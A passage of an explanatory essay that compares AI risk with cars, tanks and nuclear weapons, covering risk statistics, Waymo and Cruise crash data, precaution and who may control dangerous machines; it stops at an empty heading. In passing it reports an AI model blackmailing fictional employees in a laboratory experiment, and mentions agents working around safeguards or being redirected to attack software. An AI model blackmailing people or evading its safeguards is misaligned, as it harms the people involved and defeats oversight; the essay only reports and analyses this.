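Both assumptions behind the calculation are doubtful. The rate has surely not been constant, because the danger is concentrated in crises. According to Bunn, John F. Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, those few days carried as much risk as forty years at 1% a year. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Respondents to the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that a violent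 conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of catastrophe, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it.

The rate of nuclear war may also be changing. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could make war more likely by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. If they are right, the decades without nuclear war before such systems existed are a poor guide to the next decade.

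The years are not independent, because a tense year tends to follow another. Close calls also change what governments do afterwards. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963 because they had trouble communicating during the Cuban missile crisis. Estimating the chance of a war that would kill everyone has a further problem, because any civilisation able to check its own history will find that it has survived so far, however lucky it has been.

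The rule of three is even less useful for AI. If capable agents have been in wide use for about two years, then two years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly rates above 78%. (This figure comes from the first equation, because the shortcut 3/n fails for such a small n.) Counting tasks instead of years doesn't help. A billion tasks without a catastrophe would put the rate below three in a billion, but that would still allow as many as three catastrophes in the next billion tasks. Those tasks will also go to newer models that can do more.

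### Why accident statistics are little use for tanks

Crash statistics work for cars, and for comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, because most crashes are accidents. Millions of drivers make much the same mistakes every year, and publishing the figures doesn't lead them to make more.

Suppose a country keeps a thousand tanks at a base for thirty years, and three soldiers die in training accidents. (The numbers are invented.) That is one death a year for every 10,000 tanks, which by this measure makes a tank safer than a car. Then a new government sends the same tanks over the border, and 20,000 people die in a month. The invasion was caused by a decision rather than a failed part or a careless driver, and nobody could have predicted that decision from the training accidents.

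Averaging the two periods doesn't help either, because the combined rate is far too high for a peaceful decade and far too low for a war. An analyst needs to know who commands the tanks, what they want and who could stop them.

Accident statistics also don't capture how an enemy, unlike a worn brake, looks for the weakest point in a safety system. If an army defends one road, the attackers will probably take another, so the likelihood of each scenario depends on what the defenders have done about the others. A tank can also prevent harm by discouraging an invasion, but this benefit doesn't appear in the records because nobody can count the wars it prevented.

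Nuclear weapons mostly belong with tanks here. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median respondent thought that an accidental detonation would make no difference to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Cars occasionally belong with tanks too, as when someone deliberately drives into a crowd. AI falls into both groups. Accident statistics suit a model that gives a doctor a wrong dose, while Noah Smith's teenager with the virus calls for questions about motives and access. An agent that acts against its user's wishes is harder to classify. As with a faulty part, nobody meant the failure to happen, but a sufficiently capable agent might also work around a safeguard as an enemy would.

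### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, how well scientists understood them and how much control a person had over them. Slovic reviewed the results in *Perception of risk* (1987). Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings.

The first is dread, which is high when people see a hazard as hard to control, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects.

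People dread nuclear war more than almost any other risk, but by now they know roughly what a nuclear bomb does. Car crashes are familiar and much less dreaded, partly because drivers feel in control. Tanks are familiar too, but how much people dread them must depend heavily on whose tanks they are and whom they threaten.

Dread predicted people's views better than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' risk rankings matched yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power (power stations, not weapons) as the riskiest and motor vehicles second. Experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth.

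Slovic thought the public's disagreement with the experts was partly justified, because several of the qualities that make up dread are reasonable things to care about. Expected loss leaves out whether people chose a risk, whether they benefit from it and whether it could kill thousands at once. But dread measures how people feel, and they can be mistaken about the facts. A survey showing that people dread AI more than cars would therefore be weak evidence about how many people AI will kill, though it would be good evidence about what rules they will support.

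Slovic also noticed that people react to an accident partly for what it signals. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause an uproar if people take it as a sign of worse to come, while a train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because everybody understands how trains crash. This may explain why an AI model's blackmail of fictional employees in a laboratory experiment attracted more attention than most fatal car crashes do. The reaction makes sense if the experiment revealed something about how future models will behave.

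### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, goes further than Kaplan and Garrick. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), he and four co-authors argue that risks of ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery, should never be included in a calculation of averages.

Taleb illustrates this elsewhere with Russian roulette played for a million dollars. If six people play one round each, on average five of them get rich, and the average winnings are about $833,000. But one person who keeps playing will eventually die. Humanity is like that single player, whose fate over time can't be predicted from the average over many players.

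The mathematics is the same as for the quiet years. If an activity has a chance p of ruin in each round, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. A benefit from each round can't compensate for this, because after ruin there are no more rounds. So Taleb and his co-authors want anyone who proposes such an activity to show that it is safe, and they don't accept a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety.

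They apply this only to harm that can spread through a whole system. Car crashes do not qualify, since one crash hardly affects the chance of another elsewhere, and next year's road deaths cannot be a thousand times this year's. A tank can help to ruin a state, but the rest of the world survives. A large nuclear war comes closest, although even the hypothetical war with 116 million dead would leave most of humanity alive.

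The main objection is that the argument can rule out too much. Almost anything could conceivably lead to ruin, and so could its absence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point about strong versions of the precautionary principle, which seem to prohibit both an action and its alternative. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might deprive the world of a vaccine during the next pandemic. Supporters of nuclear deterrence and supporters of disarmament can each accuse the other of risking civilisation. Limiting the principle to systemic and plausible risks excludes the most far-fetched cases, but people still have to agree on which risks qualify, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that question.

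Certain ruin also depends on p staying above some fixed level. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. This suggests a weaker conclusion, that a society that cannot avoid a risk of ruin should care a great deal about how fast the risk is falling and should refuse to accept a permanent increase in it in exchange for ordinary gains. Under this standard, the road toll and the hypothetical war cannot be treated as equals, but nobody has to prove that a new technology is perfectly safe.

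### The three machines against a longer list of criteria

In 2002 the risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn tried to combine the engineers' measures with the public's concerns. They proposed judging a risk by the extent of the damage, its probability, the uncertainty about both, how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how long it takes to appear, and how much conflict it causes.

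Klinke and Renn then sorted risks into classes named after figures from Greek myth. The Cyclops class, named after the one-eyed giant, covers risks whose damage is fairly clear but whose probability is not, which seems to describe nuclear war. The more extreme dangers from AI seem closer to the Pythia class, named after the oracle whose prophecies were hard to interpret, where both the damage and the probability are unclear. For that class, Klinke and Renn recommend precaution, such as limiting how far a technology spreads until people understand it better.

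*A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation* (Kristensen, Aven and Ford, 2006) proposes different criteria and argues that a different view of what risk is would simplify the whole scheme. Klinke and Renn's list is still useful for seeing where each comparison holds. In the table below, the first row is expected loss, the last two are Slovic's dimensions, and the rest come from that list. The entries for cars cover crashes only. The judgments in the AI column are rough, and each begins with how settled the matter is.

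| Criterion | Cars | Tanks | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.16 million deaths a year | no useful average | minimum estimates from 5,000 to 880,000 deaths a year | Disputed: forecasts differ about sixfold |
| Damage from one event | usually one or a few deaths | up to the fall of a state | hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Disputed: from one death to human extinction |
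| Basis for the probability | plentiful records | knowledge of who commands them and why | expert judgment and near misses | Unknown for catastrophes; records are starting to exist for small harms |
| Spread | each crash is local | the war zone | possibly global, through fallout and famine | Known: one model can serve users worldwide |
| Persistence | hours, except for the victims | years of rebuilding | decades | Known for published weights, which stay in circulation; disputed for the rest |
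| Reversibility | society carries on | sometimes, after a long occupation | not after a global war | Disputed: a company can withdraw a rented model but cannot recall published weights |
| Delay | seconds | hours to months | minutes for the blast, years for cancer and famine | Unknown: some harms may build up unnoticed |
| Dread | low | depends on whose they are | very high | Disputed: a handy tool to some, a threat to humanity to others |
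| Unfamiliarity | low | low | moderate | Known: high |

The sixfold disagreement in the first row comes from the same 2022 tournament as the nuclear forecasts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster 2.1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Converted as before, the experts' forecast equals at least 1.3 million deaths a year, slightly more than the road toll, and the superforecasters' about 220,000.

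Both numbers predate ChatGPT, so neither is a current estimate. The size of the gap between them is more informative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the superforecasters as people with a record of accuracy over short periods. Nobody has such a record over eighty years, so there is no good way to decide which group to trust.

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the rows on spread and reversibility, according to Makrehchi (2025) in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. Makrehchi compares the two because both could do irreversible global harm, but adds that AI spreads far more easily, since a bomb requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Makrehchi would therefore use ordinary standards, audits and liability law for most AI, and reserve independent audits, staged releases and international coordination for the most extreme uses.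 These two groups of uses sit at opposite ends of a frequency–consequence curve. The ordinary uses, with their many small harms, can be compared with cars, and there will soon be enough incidents to count. For the extreme uses there are only forecasts, as there are for nuclear war.

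## Cars and self-driving cars as a guide to AI hazards

Ordinary cars and self-driving cars support different kinds of argument about AI. Comparing AI to an ordinary car is an analogy between two kinds of machine that are alike in some respects. A self-driving car is itself an AI system, so arguing from robotaxis to chatbots or agents means generalising from one kind of AI system to others.

Comparing self-driving cars with other AI can make a stronger argument than comparing ordinary cars with AI, because AI systems often share a mechanism. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the US road-safety regulator, argues that the software in a self-driving car and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, both make statistical guesses from patterns in their training data. The car's software guesses the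 next steering movement, while the language model guesses the next word. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* likewise treats robotaxis as an early view of problems that any AI product will have once the public uses it at scale.

A mechanism that cars and AI systems share supports only the conclusions that depend on it. A robotaxi does one job on streets its company has mapped, and the company owns the whole fleet. If those facts explain its safety record, the record is weak evidence about an AI agent that does many jobs for anyone who rents it.

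### Accepting deaths on the road

People who compare AI to ordinary cars usually argue that society accepts road deaths because cars are so useful, so it can also accept some deaths from AI, which may prove even more useful.

Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* describes how this tolerance developed in the United States. Road deaths rose with car use to a peak of more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s. Individual deaths stopped being news as the public came to accept the risk in exchange for freedom and mobility. Better technology and pressure from safety campaigners then reduced deaths until the end of the century, even though people drove more.

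Americans got used to road deaths, but they also worked for decades to reduce them. Getting used to a risk doesn't justify it. If anything makes the risk of driving tolerable, it is that most people who bear it also benefit from cars, each crash does limited damage, and a country can change its policies. If voters decide that too many people are dying, the government can lower speed limits next year.

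Those reasons also apply to many everyday harms from AI, such as an agent booking the wrong flight, but not to an engineered pandemic. Most of its victims would have had no say in the risk, and people might not get a chance to change the rules afterward.

The argument also fails as a prediction of how people will behave, because they have been less tolerant of self-driving cars than of ordinary ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complained in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expected self-driving cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), that record has not improved since 2014, with 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the United States. By contrast, Uber's self-driving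 programme ended because one of its test cars killed a single pedestrian in 2018.

Some of this double standard is reasonable. The blog Safe Autonomy argues that a self-driving car must be safer than human drivers on average, and must also avoid driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. If a fleet halved total deaths but killed more child pedestrians, parents would still have good grounds to object.

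### Whether self-driving cars are safer than people

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would need

3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

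without a single death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public began using them.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it isn't the proof they described, which required a record with no deaths. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Researchers have mostly counted injuries and airbag deployments instead, which are common enough to compare after far fewer miles.

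Waymo publishes these rates for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an estimate of how human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

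The top row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. All three rows include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The largest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The improvement is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

The company calculated these figures itself, though the methods come from peer-reviewed papers and the crash reports are public. The newest of those papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* summarises the paper's main results as 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at junctions.

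The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Because companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 159 incidents met that standard, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

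By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. In San Francisco, its rate for all crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was slightly higher.

Estimates of how much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from geography and reporting. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Both teams find that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, so it is much more certain that there is a reduction than how large it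 is.

Insurance data are evidence against another possible explanation for the results, that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 14% of crashes involving an empty self-driving car and 44% of those with passengers aboard, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out,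 unless the empty cars add to traffic and cause more crashes overall.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, while human drivers had 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 for every 50 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of covering Waymo's distance without a fatal crash.

The average human crash rate also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for them.

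Even with these limits, the data show that AI can be made safer than people at one dangerous job or more, since Waymo's cars drive with fewer injuries than human drivers do. The data don't show that AI is usually safer, even on the road. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates, and a company with a bad record has little reason to release the figures.

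### Odd failures and the Cruise collision

In 2023, Cummings drew a much gloomier lesson from self-driving cars. She argued that automation moves human error from driving to writing the software, where it is harder to find. The software then fails in ways nobody predicted, because no training data covers everything that can happen on a road. Engineers call such a system brittle, meaning it works well in familiar conditions and fails abruptly outside them.

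Several of Cummings's examples come from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The oncoming car hit it, and passengers in both were hurt. In March 2023 another Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser measurements.

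The best-known case came a few months after Cummings's article. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to most collisions, but a human driver would normally have got out to look first.

California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had at first not told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and ended its driverless service, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Cruise had published so little mileage data that outsiders still can't tell whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

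Crash data since then have been more favorable to self-driving cars than Cummings's assessment. She wrote that they seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars with human drivers, perhaps because they sometimes brake hard for no visible reason. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind about 40% less often than human drivers, although with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be zero. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often.

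A system with a low crash rate can still be brittle and fail in ways that no competent person would. For someone choosing a taxi, the crash rate matters most, but strange failures make safeguards harder to design because people prepare for the mistakes they can imagine.

Cummings expected language models to be as unreliable as self-driving cars whenever the world did not match their training data, and thought they could not judge when their own estimates were good enough. The strong version of that claim has held up poorly, since agents can now finish a working week's worth of programming. The weaker claim, that developers will not foresee many of the failures, depends only on the mechanism that cars and language models share, so it applies well to language models. Claude's blackmail of fictional employees is a good example of such a failure.

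### Whether slow spread gives safety time to catch up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that AI will change society gradually. *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building products, and the spread of those products through society. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but the later stages take longer, and they think most benefits and risks arise during those stages.

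Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone and developers could expand each round only a little beyond the last. They expect similarly slow progress in other high-stakes work, which would give regulators and companies time to learn.

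Waymo's growth partly supports them. All its driverless miles up to June 2026 equal about 45 minutes of driving by the whole United States. But growth has been quick since the service began to work well, so a few very fast years may follow twenty slow ones. eWeek reports that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months, a small part of them in a fifth city.

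The argument depends on whether the obstacles that slowed the deployment of self-driving cars will also slow other kinds of AI. Robotaxi companies had to buy vehicles and get permission to operate, and they could not simulate every danger. A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe drugs faces similar obstacles. A software company that wants an agent to write code avoids them because it can test the code cheaply and discard the failures. The agent's developer can also release a new model to all its customers on the same day.

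Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a technology can be widely available but little used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is a good answer to predictions that the economy will change overnight, but a much weaker one to concerns about misuse, because Noah Smith's teenager needs only one account, however slowly employers adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures.

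*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because effects that begin gradually can still end in many different ways.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of adoption, but they no longer present slow adoption as much of a reassurance. Their main remedy is to make society resilient to AI's failures and misuse.

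They also use self-driving cars to make a different point, citing resistance to the cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of how protecting the status quo can impede progress. The two uses are compatible, but together they show that slow adoption does harm. Caution kept unsafe robotaxis off the road, but it also delayed safer ones, and people died in crashes that a safer car might have avoided.

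### Why researchers could count the crashes

Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in nearly the same conditions because the cars operate in known cities, mostly on ordinary streets and with hardly any snow. Even so, Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in new cities or for other companies.

A general agent has no such boundary. The same model might edit a spreadsheet and then answer a medical question, and its developer can't list every use in advance. A company can create a boundary by building an agent that only processes refunds, for example, and the agent's record would then be informative about that task.

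Small harms on the road are also frequent and have much in common with large ones. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, enough for a clear comparison, and many of the things that prevent a broken arm in a collision also prevent a death. Injuries are therefore a reasonable rough guide to deaths. With AI, small harms may have little to do with large ones. Making fewer spreadsheet mistakes does not make an agent less likely to help someone build a biological weapon, and greater competence could make it more useful for that purpose.

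A third advantage is that self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers. Police forces record crashes and governments estimate the miles people drive, so a human crash rate can be calculated. There are no comparable records of how often human assistants send a confidential file to the wrong person. It also isn't clear what unit should replace the mile, because counting tasks would treat replying to an email and transferring a million dollars as equal.

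*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows that incident rates are hard to measure even for self-driving cars. It divides the self-driving incidents in a public database by 23.4 million miles of autonomous driving in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Over time, the number of incidents rose slightly and the rate per mile fell slightly, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is doubtful because the incidents came from several places, while the miles came only from California. For most other uses of AI, nobody has even a rough measure of total use from which to calculate a rate.

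Finally, crashes are hard to hide. They leave damaged cars and often injured people, and since 2021 American companies have had to report them to the regulator. But an AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months, for example if the agent enters a wrong number in a database that nobody checks.

A report can also be misleading if the company involved writes it. Jang used a language model to read the official descriptions of self-driving crashes and checked its answers against other data in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model got this right in only seven. Jang thinks the model followed the companies' framing, although it was instructed to use only the points of contact.

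### Shared faults, deliberate harm and events too rare to count

Self-driving cars with the same software might all misunderstand a road sign on the same day, unlike human drivers. Cummings describes a traffic jam in which 20 Cruise cars stopped together because they had lost their connection to the company's control centre.

Waymo has had a fault of this kind with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator is now investigating whether the recall worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the reported incidents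 happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

Shared software also has an advantage. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* points out that a human driver who passes a school bus may or may not learn from the mistake, while one properly tested update can correct thousands of cars at once. The school-bus case shows how much this advantage depends on proper testing.

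Shared faults also make the statistics less reliable. Waymo calculates its margins of error as if crashes were independent, which is roughly true in normal driving. But if a bad update made the whole fleet ignore red lights one morning, no one could have predicted it from the hundreds of millions of safe miles driven with earlier versions. A fault in one AI model could affect far more users than Waymo has cars, and those users may depend on the model for many different things.

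Deliberate harm hardly appears in the robotaxi data, partly because passengers can do little except pick a destination. The user of a general AI agent chooses its goal and can describe a harmful goal as an innocent one. A good record with robotaxi passengers is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a clever, malicious person uses such an agent. The closest equivalent for robotaxis would be a hacker taking over a fleet.

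The problem that Kalra and Paddock identified is worse for AI catastrophes, which would be far rarer than fatal crashes. If 50 million miles of driving were too few to compare death rates, a record of ordinary use can show even less about the risk of catastrophe.

### What carries over from self-driving cars

The practices that made robotaxis safer and easier to study are more useful for AI in general than their crash rates. Incident reporting is the clearest example. Teoh and colleagues found that the American system listed many crashes several times, let companies redact entire descriptions and did not require them to report miles driven. A reporting system for AI agents could avoid those mistakes from the start by using one record per incident, standard descriptions of the damage and a measure of how much people use the agents.

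Developers can also copy the way Waymo expanded. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and tested both with and without human supervisors. An AI company can give a new agent to a few users with limited permissions before expanding both the number of users and their access. A staged release works best for faults that show up early and can be corrected. It offers less protection against a user who hides bad intentions until the agent has wider powers, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't return to an earlier stage.

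People disagree about what regulators should learn from self-driving cars. In 2017 Congress considered two bills to create national rules for them and passed neither. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* blames safety advocates and accuses them of arguing in bad faith. Cummings blames pressure from industry and a shortage of technical knowledge in government. Narayanan and Kapoor are happier with the result. They argue that light rules from several regulators, who could revoke licences, rewarded careful companies, and they cite Waymo's success and the failures of Cruise and Uber as evidence. Three companies are too few to prove that safety caused success, and Waymo may also have had better technology. But Cruise's case shows that regulators can stop a dangerous service quickly when the service needs a permit and the company controls every copy.

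Waymo judges the safety of its cars with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a particular use. The company makes the case before it releases new software and later checks it against crash data, but it does not treat that data as proof that its cars are safe enough. AI developers can also write safety cases before release, without waiting for accidents. But a safety case for a general agent would need evidence that a robotaxi company can mostly do without, such as results from tests in which skilled people try to make the agent help them do harm.

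## Tanks and the question of who may own or control a dangerous machine

People who debate AI bring up cars mostly to talk about accidents, and tanks to talk about power. They use tanks to make two arguments. The ownership argument is that no private person or company should have a machine with that much force. The supplier argument is that a company that makes such a machine should not tell an army how to use it.

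### Who may own a tank gun

Noah Smith makes the ownership argument on Noahpinion. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States forbid private weapons above some level of force.
2. AI agents exceed that level, or soon will.
3. So states should restrict private control of AI agents.

Federal law allows Americans to own a tank with a working main gun, contrary to the example Smith gives for the first premise. The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires owners to register certain weapons, including "destructive devices", which include most guns with a bore of more than half an inch. *National Firearms Act (NFA)*, an archived guide from ATF, the federal firearms bureau, lists anti-tank guns as an example, and ATF's regulations put bombs and grenades in the same category. Pew Pew Tactical, a website for gun enthusiasts, also includes a tank's main gun.

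The buyer of a tank gun has to pay a $200 tax, submit fingerprints and pass a background check. Each explosive shell counts as another destructive device, with its own tax and registration. Some states ban such weapons, and armies don't sell modern tanks to the public, so working tank guns in private hands are very rare. But federal law allows people to own them if they are registered, and Smith's argument depended on a ban.

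American law does not restrict weapons according to power alone. Since 1986 it has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns, a stricter rule than it applies to a tank's cannon, which is far more powerful. This makes some sense because a machine gun is easier to hide and transport than a tank, and so easier to use in a robbery.

Federal law does ban private possession of nuclear weapons, and of germs or toxins intended as weapons, so Smith's first premise holds for weapons of mass destruction. But the tank comparison supports a milder conclusion than he draws. If AI agents are like tanks, the American precedent is to register owners and check their backgrounds.

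The second premise depends on what "more powerful than a tank" means. A tank is a poor weapon for one angry person, because it needs a crew, ammunition, fuel, mechanics and other tanks to be formidable. In 1995 a man stole one from a National Guard armoury in San Diego and crushed dozens of cars, but killed nobody before the police shot him. A man driving a rented lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016.

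If power means the number of people one user could kill, an agent that really could get a lethal virus made would be far more powerful than a tank. Smith's examples are hypothetical, and the virus plot also needs a laboratory to accept the order, which gives somebody a chance to notice. A cyberattack needs no such help, so the premise is more plausible there.

Even with the virus, Smith's teenager would not have power in the sense of being able to resist an army. The teenager could kill a great many people but could not govern a town. Smith's deeper reason for restricting private weapons is that a state must be able to defeat any private force. That reason has little to do with ordinary users of AI agents. It applies to companies, and only if frontier AI becomes as decisive in war as Smith expects.

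Even then, the state's monopoly on force has never required it to build all its weapons itself. A private company, General Dynamics, builds America's Abrams tanks in an Ohio factory that the Army owns. Although the company has finished tanks on site, it poses little risk of a coup because it has no army to crew them and its main customer is the government. An AI company is less dependent on others, since it can run its own model without recruiting anyone and sells mostly to the public. Those differences support Smith's argument and are reasons to supervise a frontier AI company more closely than a tank factory, but the government can do so in many ways without taking the model away.

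Registration also suits tanks because they are few, bulky and nearly useless to civilians. AI agents are useful to almost everyone, as Smith concedes when he compares them to cars. An AI company can register its customers, but a register of everyone who has a copy of a model's published weights would be out of date within minutes.

### The engine inside the tank

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is an enabler, closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to any particular weapon. On this view, AI corresponds to the engine inside the tank. The same kind of engine also powers ambulances and tractors, and states that strictly control tanks let almost anyone buy a diesel engine.

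Smith answers that this was true of chatbots but not of agents, which can carry out an attack themselves. He lists attacks that would need little more than an agent, such as crashing cars through their software or falsely telling military units that they are under attack.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is harmless because it is only an enabler. It doesn't show that an agent is a weapon, because the ability to do harm doesn't usually make something a weapon. The National Firearms Act excludes from "destructive devices" anything that was neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon. A general agent would fall under that exclusion, as would the airliners of 11 September 2001. After those attacks, governments had cockpit doors locked and passengers searched, but they did not reclassify airliners as weapons. States also restrict explosives used in quarries and dangerous germs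 used in research, so a technology can need strict controls without being a weapon.

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to examine what the engine comparison implies for military power. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes warfare broadly and after a long delay, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. Electricity gave armies radio, for example, but it also ran the factories that built their aircraft. Countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most.

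If AI follows that pattern, a government that seized its best AI company or cut it off from customers could weaken its own army in the long run. This is a reason not to treat frontier AI as a stock of weapons to lock up, but it doesn't settle how a general should handle a supplier's contract terms this year.

An engine maker can be relaxed about who its customers are, partly because turning an engine into a tank means adding armour, tracks and a gun, which takes a factory and is hard to hide. Turning a general AI model into a harmful one may take much less work. A user who gets past the safeguards can type a different instruction and switch a coding agent from repairing a company's software to attacking it. The engine comparison works well when adapting a model for military use takes years of engineering, as with a targeting system for a new aircraft, but it makes the risk of cyberattacks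 seem smaller than it is.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

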